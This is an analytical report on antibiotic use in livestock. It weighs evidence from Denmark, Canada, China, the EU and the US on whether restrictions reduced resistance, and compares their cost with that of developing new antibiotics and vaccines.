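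Some state and local governments have added their own rules. California has prohibited the use of medically important antibiotics "in a regular pattern" since 2018, but it collected no data before the law, so nobody can measure the law's effect. The state's first report came out late and gave the weight of medicated feed sold, not the weight of antibiotic in it. Maryland's stricter law allows preventive use only against an unusual risk of disease, which excludes routine events such as weaning, and requires the state to report how much is used, why and for how long.

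San Francisco instead required large grocery chains to report how much antibiotic their meat suppliers used. For 2019, the chains supplied figures for only one of 29 beef products from the four companies that dominate the industry, and for one of 18 pork producers. Poultry reporting was much better, with complete figures for 40% of chicken products and 74% of turkey products. The gaps in beef and pork show how little a city can learn when farms have no duty to report. They don't prove heavy use, because outsiders can't tell whether a supplier is hiding data or has none.

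In June 2026 more than 60 health, environmental and consumer groups asked the FDA to withdraw its approvals for preventive use (Wallace 2026, *Greens’ petition targets livestock antibiotic use*). The environmental law group Earthjustice (2026) claims in its summary of the petition that most antibiotics sold in the country go to whole herds or flocks for prevention. This may well be true, but neither the groups nor the FDA can confirm it without farm records.

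### The increases since 2023

American sales of medically important antibiotics for livestock rose by 16% in 2024, after seven years with little change. Tetracyclines, which make up 69% of sales, rose by 20%, and aminoglycosides, a group that includes neomycin, by 37%. Penicillins fell by 14%. CIDRAP's *US sales of antibiotics for livestock climbed 16% last year* also reports that companies had withdrawn the last over-the-counter antibiotics for animals by 2023, so the whole increase came after vets had gained control of sales.

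The FDA warns that sales do not necessarily show how much farmers use, and that changes in animal health, herd sizes and farming practices can affect sales. Farmers may also buy a drug one year and feed it to animals the next. The figures for each species are even less certain, because companies sell many products for several kinds of animal and have to estimate how much goes to each.

The poultry industry blames much of the rise in chickens on infections that followed outbreaks of avian metapneumovirus, a respiratory virus. Steven Roach of Food Animal Concerns Trust, a campaign group, doubts that the virus could explain a rise of almost 80%. Chickens account for only 4% of sales, so their rise explains roughly an eighth of the national increase. Roach attributes the rest to the lack of targets and to farmers' freedom to give antibiotics without a diagnosed infection. Farmers also had that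 freedom throughout the flat years, so it cannot explain why sales jumped in 2024, though it may explain why nothing prevented the jump.

Farm Forward calculated from FDA data that antibiotic sales per kilogram of animal were 55% lower in 2024 than in 2016 for chickens, 17% lower for cattle and 13% lower for pigs, but 14% higher for turkeys. Sales for turkeys rose by a third in 2024 alone. One year is too short to establish a trend, and the FDA had not published its 2025 figures by early December 2026.

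European sales have risen too, from a much lower level. Across 25 European countries, sales per kilogram of animal fell by 43% between 2011 and 2020. Wallinga and colleagues calculated that by 2020 the American figure was 86% higher than the European one. In 2024 EU sales for farm animals rose by 5.1%, from 43.8 to 46.1 milligrams per kilogram, while the total weight of animals stayed about the same, according to *New data released on sales of veterinary antimicrobials*, a summary of the European Medicines Agency's annual report by UEVP, a European vets' association. The agency said that the long decline "may be slowing down or reversing", but that stockpiling or disease outbreaks could have caused a temporary rise. Its next report, *New report provides first EU-level analysis of antimicrobial use by animal species* (2026), again notes a recent increase in sales.

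The rise in sales followed the EU's strictest rules so far, which have restricted preventive use since January 2022. The rules may still have worked, since sales could have been higher without them. But a law that limits the reasons for treatment does not cap the amount used.

Britain shows why antibiotic sales and use need separate records. Sales for food animals rose by 2% in 2025, to 15.9 milligrams per kilogram, while the use that farmers reported fell in both pigs and meat poultry, according to EconoTimes' *UK Food-Producing Animal Antibiotic Sales Rise 2%, Still 56% Below 2014* (2026). Other species, or stocks that farmers had not yet used, must account for the difference. Sales were still 56% below their 2014 level, so the rise has undone very little of the earlier reduction.

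### Labels and imports

Some producers go further than the law requires and sell meat as "raised without antibiotics", which shoppers pay extra for. In August 2024 the US Department of Agriculture reported that it had tested cattle destined for this market and found antibiotic residues in about 20% of samples, when there should have been none. This doesn't show how many farmers cheated, because some may have treated sick animals, as they should, and then failed to separate them from the rest. The department strongly encouraged companies to test their animals but did not make testing compulsory.

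A clean test is weak evidence that an animal never received antibiotics, because drugs leave the body and farmers must wait a set time after treatment before slaughter. In Denmark the authorities analyse about 3,000 meat samples a year and slaughterhouses another 10,000, and they rarely find residues in pork. FAO takes this as a sign that farmers respect the waiting times. The samples can't show more than that, since many of those pigs had certainly received antibiotics earlier. The 20% in the American tests is therefore more likely to underestimate than overestimate the share of the cattle that had received antibiotics. Chicken producers' claims have better support. A trade publication reported that 60% of American meat chickens grew up without any antibiotics, and the steep fall in sales for chickens up to 2020 fits that claim.

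Imports raise a similar problem. European farmers who give up growth promoters can lose business to foreign farmers who keep using them, and resistant bacteria can arrive with the meat. The EU's 2019 regulation on veterinary medicines therefore applies some of its rules to farmers abroad. Animals whose meat goes to the EU must not have received antimicrobials to promote growth or increase yield, or any of the drugs that the EU reserves for people. The requirement applies to shipments entering the EU from 3 September 2026, and the exporting country must be on an approved list.

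The EU's import rule goes further than US law for American exporters, because the FDA's reform covered only medically important drugs and left farmers free to use others for growth. But the rule does not apply the EU's restrictions on preventive use to imports, so an American farmer could feed pigs tetracycline for weeks to prevent disease and still sell the pork to Europe. An official vet in the exporting country must certify that each shipment complies, but if the country has no national record of what each farm uses, the vet has little to check the farmer's word against.

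## Did antibiotic resistance fall?

Cutting antibiotic use protects patients only if resistance falls. Resistance in farm animals usually fell, often by more than half within a few years. Healthy people also carried fewer resistant bacteria in some of the places researchers checked. Showing that fewer patients caught resistant infections is much harder. The best evidence on that comes from Canada and China, because such infections were already rare in Denmark.

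### Bacteria in farm animals

Most growth promoters act only against Gram-positive bacteria, one of two large groups that biologists distinguish by their cell walls. Researchers measuring the effect of the Danish withdrawal therefore looked mainly at enterococci, Gram-positive bacteria that live in the guts of animals and people. Enterococci are usually harmless, but one species, *Enterococcus faecium*, can cause serious infections in hospital patients and often resists several drugs.

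In 1995 the Danish vet Frank Aarestrup reported that 80% of chickens from conventional farms carried bacteria resistant to vancomycin, as Levy recounts. None of the chickens from organic farms, which used no growth promoters, carried them. Denmark banned avoparcin that year and set up a national programme, DANMAP, to test bacteria from animals, meat and people. Its animal samples come from slaughterhouses that handle nearly all the country's chickens and pigs. The laboratory tests one randomly chosen colony from each sample, so the results estimate what share of the bacteria are resistant.

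| Bacteria | Drug they resisted | Before withdrawal | After withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. faecium* in chickens | Vancomycin (related to avoparcin) | 60–80% | under 3% in 2005 |
| *E. faecium* in chickens | Streptogramins (including virginiamycin) | 60–80% | 5–35% by 2001 |
| *E. faecium* in pigs | Erythromycin (related to tylosin) | 80% in 1997 | under 20% by 2001 |
| *Campylobacter coli* in pigs | Erythromycin | 66% in 1998 | 20% in 2005 |

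The 2005 figure comes from Hammerum, Heuer and colleagues (2007), in *Danish Integrated Antimicrobial Resistance Monitoring and Research Program*. The other figures for *E. faecium* come from WHO's panel, which gave ranges for chickens because it grouped several drugs together. The figures for *Campylobacter*, a common cause of food poisoning, come from Hao and colleagues. Virginiamycin matters because bacteria that resist it also resist a newer streptogramin that doctors use against vancomycin-resistant enterococci.

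These falls are hard to explain without the withdrawals. Farmers stopped using avoparcin in 1995, virginiamycin in January 1998 and most of the tylosin over the next two years. Resistance to each drug fell after its withdrawal, a sequence that a general improvement in hygiene would be unlikely to produce. *E. coli* provides another check because it is Gram-negative, so most growth promoters had never affected it. Its resistance did not change noticeably after the withdrawal in either healthy or sick animals.

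Resistant bacteria did not disappear, however. Hao and colleagues cite a study that found vancomycin-resistant *E. faecium* in 47% of chicken droppings 15 years after the EU banned avoparcin. The researchers grew the samples in the presence of vancomycin so that only resistant bacteria multiplied, a selective method that detects them even when they are very rare. If 2% of the *E. faecium* in every chicken resisted vancomycin, testing one random colony per bird would find resistance in about 2 birds in 100, while a selective test might find it in nearly all of them. The number of resistant bacteria that reach people probably matters more than the number of birds carrying a few, and by that measure the ban worked. But the remaining resistant bacteria can multiply again if farmers use a drug that favours them.

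### How one drug preserved resistance to another

After the avoparcin ban, vancomycin resistance fell quickly in chickens, but in pigs it stayed at around 15–20% of *E. faecium* for several years. Hammerum and colleagues attribute the difference to tylosin use in pigs. Nearly all the vancomycin-resistant *E. faecium* in Danish pigs belonged to a single strain, which carried the gene for vancomycin resistance on the same mobile piece of DNA as a gene for resistance to tylosin and other macrolides. Feeding pigs tylosin therefore favoured bacteria that could survive vancomycin, even when the pigs received nothing related to vancomycin. Farmers used more tylosin after the ban but cut back sharply in 1998, and vancomycin resistance in pigs fell significantly in 1999 and 2000. In chickens, the resistant bacteria belonged to many strains, and resistance did not depend on tylosin in the same way.

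WHO's panel believed that feeding tylosin for growth had done much more to maintain erythromycin resistance than using it as medicine. The totals alone do not prove this. Farmers used 89% less tylosin in 2001 than in 1996, so resistance could have fallen from 80% to under 20% even if a kilogram contributed equally to resistance in both uses. The panel's point about timing is more persuasive. Finishers ate tylosin in the months before slaughter, whereas resistant bacteria in a treated weaner had time to die out. In 2001 the average pig received 6.2 of its 7.9 days of treatment as a weaner. Those days may therefore have put fewer resistant bacteria into the food supply than the same number of days on growth promoters, though the panel wanted more studies before relying on this.

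Chicken farmers kept feeding their birds ionophores, which looked safe because doctors do not use them. Researchers had long suspected that one of them, narasin, helped vancomycin resistance to survive. Frederiksen, Granstad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Narasin used as a feed additive in conventional rearing of broilers*. They gave newly hatched chicks almost identical strains of *E. faecium*, one resistant to vancomycin and another resistant to both vancomycin and narasin. They then raised the chicks in groups of 15 for five weeks, with or without narasin in the feed.

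In birds that ate narasin, the strain resistant only to vancomycin fell below detectable levels by day 34. The strain resistant to both vancomycin and narasin ended up more numerous than in birds on plain feed. Narasin therefore favours vancomycin resistance only when the bacteria also carry narasin-resistance genes, as some Scandinavian poultry strains do. The experiment is a weak test of a second ionophore, lasalocid, because the feed contained only 19% of the intended dose.

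Each combination of strain and feed had only one pen, so conditions in a single pen could have affected all 15 birds in it. National records are consistent with the results, though. Norwegian farmers stopped using narasin in 2015–2016, and the country's selective tests have not found vancomycin-resistant enterococci in chickens since. Swedish farmers still use it, and the same test found resistant *E. faecium* in 5% of Swedish samples in 2020.

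### Bacteria that healthy people carry

A small American experiment from the 1970s suggests that resistance can move from animals to people and fade again within months. Stuart Levy, a microbiologist at Tufts University, had chickens on a farm fed oxytetracycline, according to a journalist also named Levy. Within six months the people living there also carried tetracycline-resistant gut bacteria, and plasmids made those bacteria resistant to several other drugs. Six months after the drug was removed from the feed, most of the workers no longer carried the resistant bacteria. This was a single farm, and its residents had far more contact with chickens than most people do.

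In the Netherlands, researchers found that vancomycin-resistant enterococci became significantly less common in both healthy people and farm animals within two years of the avoparcin ban. This suggests that people had been picking up the bacteria from animals or meat.

A comparison of two Dutch nursing homes points to meat in particular. *Use of Antimicrobial Growth Promoters in Food Animals and Enterococcus faecium Resistance* (Wegener, Aarestrup and colleagues, 1999) reports that none of the 42 residents of a vegetarian home carried vancomycin-resistant *E. faecium*, while 6 of the 62 residents of a non-vegetarian home did. If diet made no difference, all six carriers would be in the second home by chance about 4% of the time. That calculation treats the six cases as independent, but people who share a kitchen and nurses can infect one another. The journalist Levy's figure for Dutch meat-eaters,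 20%, is twice the rate in the non-vegetarian home, probably because it counts the same six people as a share of the 32 residents who had any *E. faecium*.

The Danish evidence on people is limited. Researchers tested a small group of healthy volunteers in 1996 and another 50 people in 2002. The share of *E. faecium* samples that resisted streptogramins fell from 7 of 24 to none of 19, but erythromycin resistance in the related species *E. faecalis* rose from 8 of 97 samples to 10 of 27. The panel suggested that extra tylosin treatment of pigs might explain the increase. This seems unlikely, because total tylosin use had fallen by almost nine-tenths and erythromycin resistance had fallen in *E. faecalis* from pigs. Doctors' prescriptions or an unrepresentative sample could also explain the increase.

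Nobody in either group carried vancomycin-resistant enterococci, so these surveys could not show an improvement. Between 2002 and 2007, Danish researchers screened 485 healthy volunteers with the more sensitive selective method and found resistant enterococci in five. WHO's panel noted that infections linked to resistance from growth promoters had been rare in Denmark both before and after the withdrawal. The withdrawal was meant to stop a problem from emerging, so the number of sick people is weak evidence of whether the policy worked.

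### Vancomycin-resistant infections in hospitals

Critics of the European bans pointed out that hospital infections with vancomycin-resistant enterococci had risen in Europe. *The Poultry Site*'s summary of *The European ban on growth-promoting antibiotics and emerging consequences* (2003) notes this rise. It accepts that resistance fell in the enterococci carried by people, but calls this the only effect in humans attributable to the bans.

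The American record helps explain how both could be true. The United States never approved avoparcin, but its hospitals used a great deal of vancomycin, and by the 2010s about 20,000 American patients a year were catching vancomycin-resistant enterococci, and 1,300 of them died. In the 1990s resistant enterococci were much more common among the general public in Europe than in the United States, where they stayed mostly in hospitals. Hospitals can therefore produce this kind of resistance without farms contributing, so a ban on avoparcin would not be expected to stop it from spreading between patients.

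The two sources are not completely separate, though. Studies in mice, and one in humans, have shown that enterococci can pass the vancomycin-resistance gene to one another in the gut. A farm strain that is poorly suited to infecting people could therefore pass the gene to a strain that spreads easily in hospitals. Even if this happened rarely, it could matter a great deal, and counts of how many people carry farm strains would not detect it.

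In a 2017 *Joint Scientific Opinion* for the European regulators EMA and EFSA, Murphy, Ricci and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that using fewer antibiotics on farms reduces resistance in animals and food. But governments had often introduced several measures at once, and few countries had long, consistent records. They concluded that farm use affects human health, but that nobody could yet quantify the effect.

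### Quebec's chicken hatcheries

Canada offers a more direct test because researchers there tracked the same kind of resistance in chicken meat and in patients. Hatcheries in Quebec used to inject ceftiofur into eggs, an off-label use, to prevent navel infections in chicks. Ceftiofur is closely related to ceftriaxone, the drug of choice for severe *Salmonella* infections in children and pregnant women, and bacteria that resist one almost always resist the other. After a government report found high resistance in chicken, the hatcheries voluntarily stopped in 2005 and 2006. In 2007 the industry announced that it would resume using the drug for up to six months a year.

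*Ceftiofur Resistance in Salmonella enterica Serovar Heidelberg from Chicken Meat and Humans* (Dutil, Irwin and colleagues, 2010) tracked *E. coli* and Heidelberg, a type of *Salmonella* that tends to cause more severe illness than other types. Its figures for Ontario, where hatcheries never announced a withdrawal, provide a comparison. The table shows the share of bacteria resistant to ceftiofur.

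| Province and source | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec, *E. coli* in chicken | 34% | 6% | 18% |
| Quebec, *Salmonella* Heidelberg in chicken | 62% | 7% | 18% |
| Quebec, *Salmonella* Heidelberg in patients | 36% | 8% | 12% |
| Ontario, *E. coli* in chicken | 21% | 22% | 24% |
| Ontario, *Salmonella* Heidelberg in chicken | 58% | 21% | 14% |
| Ontario, *Salmonella* Heidelberg in patients | 38% | 10% | 32% |

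In Quebec, the timing of changes in resistance closely matched the withdrawal. Resistance in chicken began to fall right after the first quarter of 2005, and resistance in patients began to fall one quarter later, as one would expect if people were catching the bacteria from chicken. When the hatcheries went back to the drug, resistance in *E. coli* tripled. Resistance in *Salmonella* also rose, but the increases were too small to rule out chance with so few samples. The 7% in chicken in 2006, for example, was one sample out of 14.

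Resistance among Ontario's *Salmonella* patients fell by almost as much as in Quebec, although no withdrawal was announced there. Dutil and colleagues suggest that Ontario received chicks and meat from Quebec, or that its hatcheries also cut back for a while. But either change should also have lowered resistance in Ontario's *E. coli*, which hardly changed. A resistant strain of *Salmonella* may have risen and declined in both provinces partly for reasons unrelated to ceftiofur. The *E. coli* figures are therefore the best evidence that stopping ceftiofur reduced resistance in chicken. It probably also reduced resistance in patients, but by how much is uncertain.

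The evidence linking meat to human infections is stronger than the Ontario comparison alone suggests. Across provinces and years, the share of chicken contaminated with resistant Heidelberg correlated strongly (0.91) with the rate of resistant Heidelberg infections in people. Beef and pork were unlikely sources, since the researchers had found no resistant Heidelberg in them.

Resistance later rose again, peaking in 2014 at 58% of Heidelberg in Canadian retail chicken (Carson, Li and colleagues, 2019, *Ceftiofur-resistant Salmonella enterica serovar Heidelberg of poultry origin*). In May that year the industry ended preventive use of ceftiofur and similar drugs, and by 2016 resistance had fallen to 12%. Resistance had now fallen twice after hatcheries cut back, and had risen when they resumed. This repeated pattern is better evidence that the cutbacks reduced resistance than a single fall,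 which could easily have had another cause.

Few lives were directly at stake. *Salmonella* food poisoning of all types led to about 925 hospital admissions and 17 deaths a year in Canada between 2000 and 2010, and only some of those patients had ceftriaxone-resistant Heidelberg. The larger concern is that the resistance can spread between bacteria. Researchers found identical resistance plasmids in *Salmonella* and *E. coli* from the same chicken, and *E. coli* also infects people.

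### China's colistin ban

China ended the use of a growth promoter on a much larger scale. Farmers there fed colistin, a last-resort hospital drug, to pigs and poultry to make them grow faster. After researchers discovered *mcr-1*, a colistin resistance gene carried on plasmids, the government withdrew colistin as a feed additive in November 2016 and enforced the ban from April 2017.

Wang, Xu and colleagues compared the years before and after China's colistin ban, using national sales records and *E. coli* from animals and people, including pigs and chickens in 23 provinces. CIDRAP's *Study finds short-term impact of China's ban on colistin for animals* (2020) reports that resistance fell significantly in both pigs and chickens. *Clinical Impact of Colistin Banning in Food Animal on mcr-1-Positive Enterobacteriaceae* reports that, among people in hospitals in 24 large cities, the share carrying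 bacteria with *mcr-1* fell from 14.3% in 2016 to 6.3% in 2019. On one large pig farm, the share fell from 86.4% to 5.6%.

Separate records of patients show a similar turning point:

- In Beijing the share of patients' gut-type bacteria with *mcr-1* climbed from zero in 2009 to 1.8% in 2016, then declined.
- In Zhejiang province, the gene turned up in about 3% of patients' *E. coli* in 2016 and 2017 and in less than 1% in the next two years, according to *Genomic Insights into the Colistin Resistant mcr-Carrying Escherichia coli Strains*. Only 13 of the 882 samples carried it, so the yearly figures are rough.
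- *Carriage and Transmission of mcr-1 in Salmonella Typhimurium* covers 5,354 *Salmonella* samples from people with diarrhoea in Guangdong. Colistin resistance first appeared there in 2012, rose quickly from 2013 to 2016 and fell sharply from 2017.

The ban covered the whole country, so no province could serve as a comparison. But separate datasets show a rising trend in resistance reversing in several places and two kinds of bacteria at about the time of the ban, which makes another cause unlikely. Farmers could still use colistin made before April 2017, which may explain why resistance peaked around then rather than when the government first announced the ban.

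The fall was uneven. In poultry, *Mobile Colistin Resistance (mcr) Gene-Containing Organisms in Poultry Sector* pools earlier studies in which 19% of *E. coli* samples (1,262 of 6,703) carried *mcr-1* before the ban and 12% (335 of 2,689) did afterwards. The samples came from different farms and studies, so the comparison is crude. Among hospital inpatients, *Prevalence of mcr-1 in Colonized Inpatients, China, 2011–2019* found a fall after the ban and then a plateau at around 5.3%. Resistance to other drugs hardly fell, according to *Withdrawal of Colistin Reduces Incidence of mcr-1-Harboring IncX4-Type Plasmids*, which compared the same farm before and after the ban.

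### Results that went the other way

After Danish farmers stopped using growth promoters, tetracycline resistance increased in *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a type common in pigs. It also increased in the Typhimurium infections that Danes caught within Denmark, probably from Danish pork. WHO's panel thought that vets prescribing more tetracycline for pigs had probably contributed.

The extra treatment may not have been the whole cause. *E. coli* from the same kind of pigs showed no such increase, although they were exposed to the same drug. Resistance to sulfonamides, another group of antibiotics, rose in *Salmonella* from patients even though farmers were using less of them. The spread of a strain that already resisted several drugs would explain both observations. The panel had attributed an earlier increase, from 1996 to 1999, mainly to such strains.

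The harm to patients was probably small, because Danish doctors did not treat *Salmonella* with tetracycline. There was still some harm, because tetracycline clears away competing gut bacteria, so someone who takes it for another illness is more likely to fall ill from resistant *Salmonella*.

Opponents of the withdrawal had expected food-poisoning bacteria of all kinds to increase. *Modelling the effects of antibiotic usage in livestock on human salmonellosis* notes that some studies have linked cuts in farm antibiotics to more of these bacteria in livestock. Denmark's records do not show this. Evans and Wegener (2003), in *Antimicrobial Growth Promoters and Salmonella spp., Campylobacter spp. in Poultry and Swine*, found that the share of chicken flocks with *Salmonella* fell from 14.4% in 1995–1997 to 2.4% in 1999–2001, and the share of pork samples with it fell from 1.1% to 0.8%. The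 share of chicken flocks with *Campylobacter* rose from 35.3% to 40.8%, but this difference could be due to chance.

Evans and Wegener warned against crediting the withdrawal with the fall in *Salmonella*, because the decline had begun earlier and Denmark was running a campaign against the bacteria. Recorded *Salmonella* infections in Danes dropped from 95 per 100,000 people in 1997 to 39 in 2002. This still matters for judging resistance, because when total infections fall by more than half, the share that resist a drug has to more than double before the number of resistant infections goes up.

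The withdrawal did not stop MRSA either, and Murphy and colleagues describe the continuing spread of livestock-associated MRSA. European farmers were still treating pigs with antibiotics and giving piglets zinc oxide, which Murphy and colleagues warn may itself favour resistant bacteria. Denmark's recorded MRSA cases in people rose from 97 in 2000 to 856 in 2005, but that count includes every kind of MRSA and people who carried it without falling ill, so it is weak evidence of how much pigs contributed.

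### Why some resistance fades and some persists

Resistance often costs bacteria something, such as the energy to copy extra genes. The gut is crowded, so a strain that grows slightly more slowly than its neighbours loses ground once the drug is gone. If resistant bacteria leave a fraction *s* fewer descendants than others in each generation, then

ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria after *n* generations = starting ratio × (1 − *s*)^*n*

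Suppose that 80% of the bacteria are resistant and that *s* is 1%. The resistant share then takes about 430 generations to fall to 5%, or about seven months if the bacteria divide twice a day. If *s* is 0.1%, the same fall takes about six years, and if *s* is zero, resistance does not decline. These numbers are invented, but they show why resistance to two drugs withdrawn on the same day can fall at very different rates.

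Another drug can also favour resistant bacteria enough to outweigh the disadvantage of carrying resistance. Tylosin favoured pig bacteria that kept their vancomycin resistance, and narasin can do the same in chickens. Erythromycin resistance in *Campylobacter* from Danish pigs stopped falling and stayed between 10% and 20% from 2006 to 2010, perhaps because vets were still prescribing macrolides. China's ban covered colistin only as a growth promoter, so treating sick animals with it could help to keep *mcr-1* in circulation. In Guangdong, the *mcr-1* that survived in *Salmonella* was mostly on one type of plasmid in one successful strain, which often also carried resistance to other important drugs.

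Resistant bacteria can also keep arriving from elsewhere. In 2012, 36% of Danish chicken meat samples and 61% of imported ones contained *E. coli* that resisted penicillins and cephalosporins. Danish farmers had never given their chickens cephalosporins. Danish researchers traced the bacteria to grandparent birds imported from Scotland. Those birds had received cephalosporins shortly after hatching and passed the bacteria on to their descendants.

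## Was restriction cheaper than new drugs and vaccines?

Restricting growth promoters was probably cheaper than new drugs and vaccines. Giving up growth promoters cost Danish pig farmers about one euro a pig. A single new antibiotic costs roughly $1.5 billion to bring to market, and bacteria start to become resistant to it as soon as doctors prescribe it. But a ban on farm drugs cannot cure patients whose infections already resist the usual treatments, so a country that restricts antibiotics still needs some new ones. Vaccines and hygiene compare better with restriction than new drugs do, because they prevent infections and so give farmers less reason to buy antibiotics.

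### The supply of new antibiotics

In the 1950s new drugs were a good answer to resistance. Penicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of wound infections, was killing people around the world, but chemists were finding new antibiotics so quickly that doctors could often switch to another. *Optimal Antibiotic Usage with Resistance and Endogenous Technological Change* (Secchi and Babcock, 2001) lists nine main families of antibacterial drugs, of which seven were discovered between 1929 and 1952, one in 1962 and one in 1987.

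This success made restriction look unnecessary. Interest in resistance research fell during the 1950s, and Stewart suggests that people expected the drug industry to stay ahead of the bacteria. The bacteriologist Mary Barber seems to have run the first trials of restricting antibiotics within a hospital, but hardly anyone noticed them. By the late 1960s the discovery of new drugs was slowing, and more than 80% of *S. aureus* infections were resistant, inside and outside hospitals. New drugs had delayed the problem by about 20 years, and for most of that time governments had been allowing more uses of the old ones.

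The supply of new antibacterial products is now thin. WHO's *Analysis of antibacterial agents in clinical and preclinical development* (2025) counted 90 in human trials or awaiting approval in February 2025. CIDRAP's *Reports identify weakness in global pipeline for new antibiotics, diagnostics* gives the 2023 count as 97. Fifty of the 90 are conventional drugs, and the rest include antibodies and viruses that attack bacteria. In the 14 months before the 2025 count, regulators approved four products and developers abandoned ten.

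Many of the 90 products resemble existing drugs, so fewer are truly new. The easiest way to make a new antibiotic is to modify an old one, as chemists did when they made methicillin from penicillin, but bacteria that resist the old drug often partly resist the new one too. WHO judged that none of the three conventional drugs approved in those 14 months was innovative. Of the 27 conventional drugs still in trials for infections other than tuberculosis, only five had no known cross-resistance with existing drugs, and another ten might turn out to have none. Only five of these 15 potentially innovative drugs work against the bacteria that WHO considers most critical.

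### Why companies gave up

Hollis and Ahmed cite estimates that each new drug that reaches the market costs between $500 million and more than $1.5 billion. In 2017, the health economist Adrian Towse and colleagues estimated the cost of a new antibiotic at about $1.5 billion, and a witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the average drug costs about $2 billion (openparliament.ca). Much of the money is spent on projects that fail. By one estimate, only 1.5% to 3.5% of antibiotic projects get from basic research to approval, and those that do can take 15 years or more.

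Sales do not cover such costs. To keep a new antibiotic effective, doctors reserve it for patients whose infections resist the older ones, which reduces sales, and most of those patients need it only for a short time. Its expected revenue over its first eight years is at best around $240 million.

Achaogen, a small Californian company, won American approval for its antibiotic plazomicin in 2018 and went bankrupt the following year. Wells, Nguyen and Harbarth, in *Novel insights from financial analysis of the failure to commercialise plazomicin*, report that most small companies with an antibacterial drug approved in the United States since 2010 have gone bankrupt or sold up at a loss. These failures matter because small and medium-sized companies are responsible for three-quarters of the drugs in late-stage development. Plazomicin is still available, but in so few places that WHO expects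 nobody to carry out the planned studies in children.

Restricting farm use could make this problem worse by reducing drug companies' sales, but the effect is probably small. The antibiotics that American farmers bought in 2012 were worth about $246 million at wholesale prices, and most of that was for old drugs that any manufacturer can make. Losing part of that market would do little to discourage a company from developing a new hospital drug.

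### Public money for new drugs

Governments have responded by paying for antibiotics in other ways. CARB-X, a non-profit partnership based at Boston University, helps develop new antibacterial products. Its director, Kevin Outterson, said in Global Health NOW's *The Superbug Fight Needs a Better Business Model* (2024) that the supply of new antibiotics could collapse within four to eight years, mainly because their makers cannot stay in business. His organisation depends on public support for such research, but the bankruptcies support his explanation.

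Grants help a company develop a drug but don't add to its income afterwards. Britain therefore tried a subscription, in which the National Health Service pays a set price for access to an antibiotic, regardless of how much doctors use, so the company has no reason to push sales. The pilot covered two drugs, cefiderocol and ceftazidime–avibactam. Officials had too little evidence from patients, so they estimated what the drugs were worth partly from laboratory tests and expert judgement. Sweden tried a milder version, in which the state pays for each use but guarantees the company a minimum income.

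These payments need to be large to keep a company going. Outterson has estimated that a new antibiotic needs about $310 million a year in worldwide revenue for ten years, or $3.1 billion per drug, and has proposed that rich countries share the bill in proportion to the size of their economies. That is hard to arrange because every country gains from a new antibiotic and each would prefer another to pay for it, which Weldon, Liddell and Outterson call a "volunteer's dilemma" in *How Can Environmental Governance Help Us Tackle Antimicrobial Resistance?*

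Another method puts the cost on people who buy other medicines. Politico's *Number of drug candidates to fight superbugs shrinks significantly* (2026) describes a voucher that the EU recently approved for companies that develop new antimicrobials. It gives an extra year of patent protection on another of the company's medicines, and the company can sell the voucher to a competitor. Researchers simulated a similar American plan on ten antibiotics approved between 2007 and 2016. The plan would cost $4.5 billion, or $450 million per antibiotic, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Plan rewarding drugmakers for new antibiotics would cost $4.5B over 10 years*. If companies could use the vouchers on any drug, not just those that had gone through fast-track approval, the total would rise to $26.9 billion, or about $2.7 billion per antibiotic.

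None of this guarantees that patients benefit. Darrow and Powers (2025) point out that an American presidential advisory council suggested a reward of $1 billion to $2 billion per drug in 2017 without requiring evidence that the drug improved patients' outcomes. A government could pay full price for a drug that works no better than the ones it already has.

### Vaccines and hygiene

Norwegian salmon farming is the best case for countermeasures. Farmed fish are prone to infection because they live close together under stress, so farmers elsewhere commonly put antibiotics in the feed. Some of the feed goes uneaten, and as much as 80% of the drug ends up in the water through the fish's waste, according to Hollis and Ahmed. Norwegian farmers vaccinated their fish instead, which removed most of the need for antibiotics.

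A vaccine also avoids the commercial problem that ruined Achaogen. Nobody needs to hold a fish vaccine in reserve, so the manufacturer can sell a dose for every fish. Vaccination does not favour drug-resistant bacteria, and each vaccinated fish makes an outbreak less likely among its neighbours.

Vaccines do not replace antibiotics equally well in every animal. Each vaccine protects against particular microbes, so vaccination can replace antibiotics only where a few microbes cause most of the disease. Danish pig farmers almost doubled their use of vaccines between 2009 and 2017, but they still rely on antibiotics for newly weaned piglets, whose diarrhoea has several causes.

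Better use of vaccines could prevent about 106,000 human deaths from antimicrobial resistance a year, according to a WHO estimate cited in Botgros's *Tackling antimicrobial resistance*, a presentation from the EU's medicines agency. That is only about a tenth of the total, which WHO puts at more than a million a year.

*Costing Antimicrobial Resistance Interventions*, a working paper from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, estimates that giving every child in the world a group of standard vaccines would cost $4.7 billion a year, the price of about three new antibiotics. Better household water, sanitation and hygiene would cost $215 billion a year. Counting all of either sum as spending on resistance would be misleading, because vaccines and clean water also prevent a great deal of illness that has nothing to do with resistant bacteria.

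Drug companies and campaigners often quote a much more favourable figure. European Pharmaceutical Manufacturer's *Reducing antibiotic resistance could add 88 billion a year* reports a 2024 study which found that spending $63 billion a year on new antimicrobials and better access to them could bring benefits of $1.7 trillion a year by 2050, a return of 27 to 1. The estimate depends on forecasts of resistance 25 years ahead. It also combines new drugs with wider access to existing ones, and the wider access may account for much of the benefit. The witness in the Canadian parliament agreed that the world needs new drugs but did not think they were the best value for money.

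Prevention is cheap compared with its benefits, yet most governments do too little of it. WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) reports that 173 countries have a plan for dealing with resistance, but only 22% of countries say they have funded and fully carried out their plan.

### What the figures allow one to compare

At WHO's figure of 7.75 kroner a pig and about 22.5 million pigs a year, the Danish withdrawal cost farmers about 174 million kroner a year, or 23 million euros. At the 2002 exchange rate of about one dollar to the euro, it would take more than 60 years for these losses to equal the cost of one new antibiotic. In the economic model that WHO published, the loss was about twice as large, 363 million kroner a year, which would shorten this to about 30 years.

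The comparison favours restriction, because Denmark is a small country and the whole world can use a new antibiotic. The United States raises about 100 million pigs a year. If American farmers lost as much per pig as Danish ones did, they would lose roughly $100 million a year, and 15 years of losses would equal the cost of one antibiotic. The National Research Council forecast losses of $1.2 billion to $2.5 billion a year for all American livestock, which is about the cost of one new antibiotic every year. Danish experience suggests that this forecast was too high for pigs and chickens, so restriction still looks like the cheaper policy. The Danish figure leaves out the cost of changes to buildings, which would narrow the gap.

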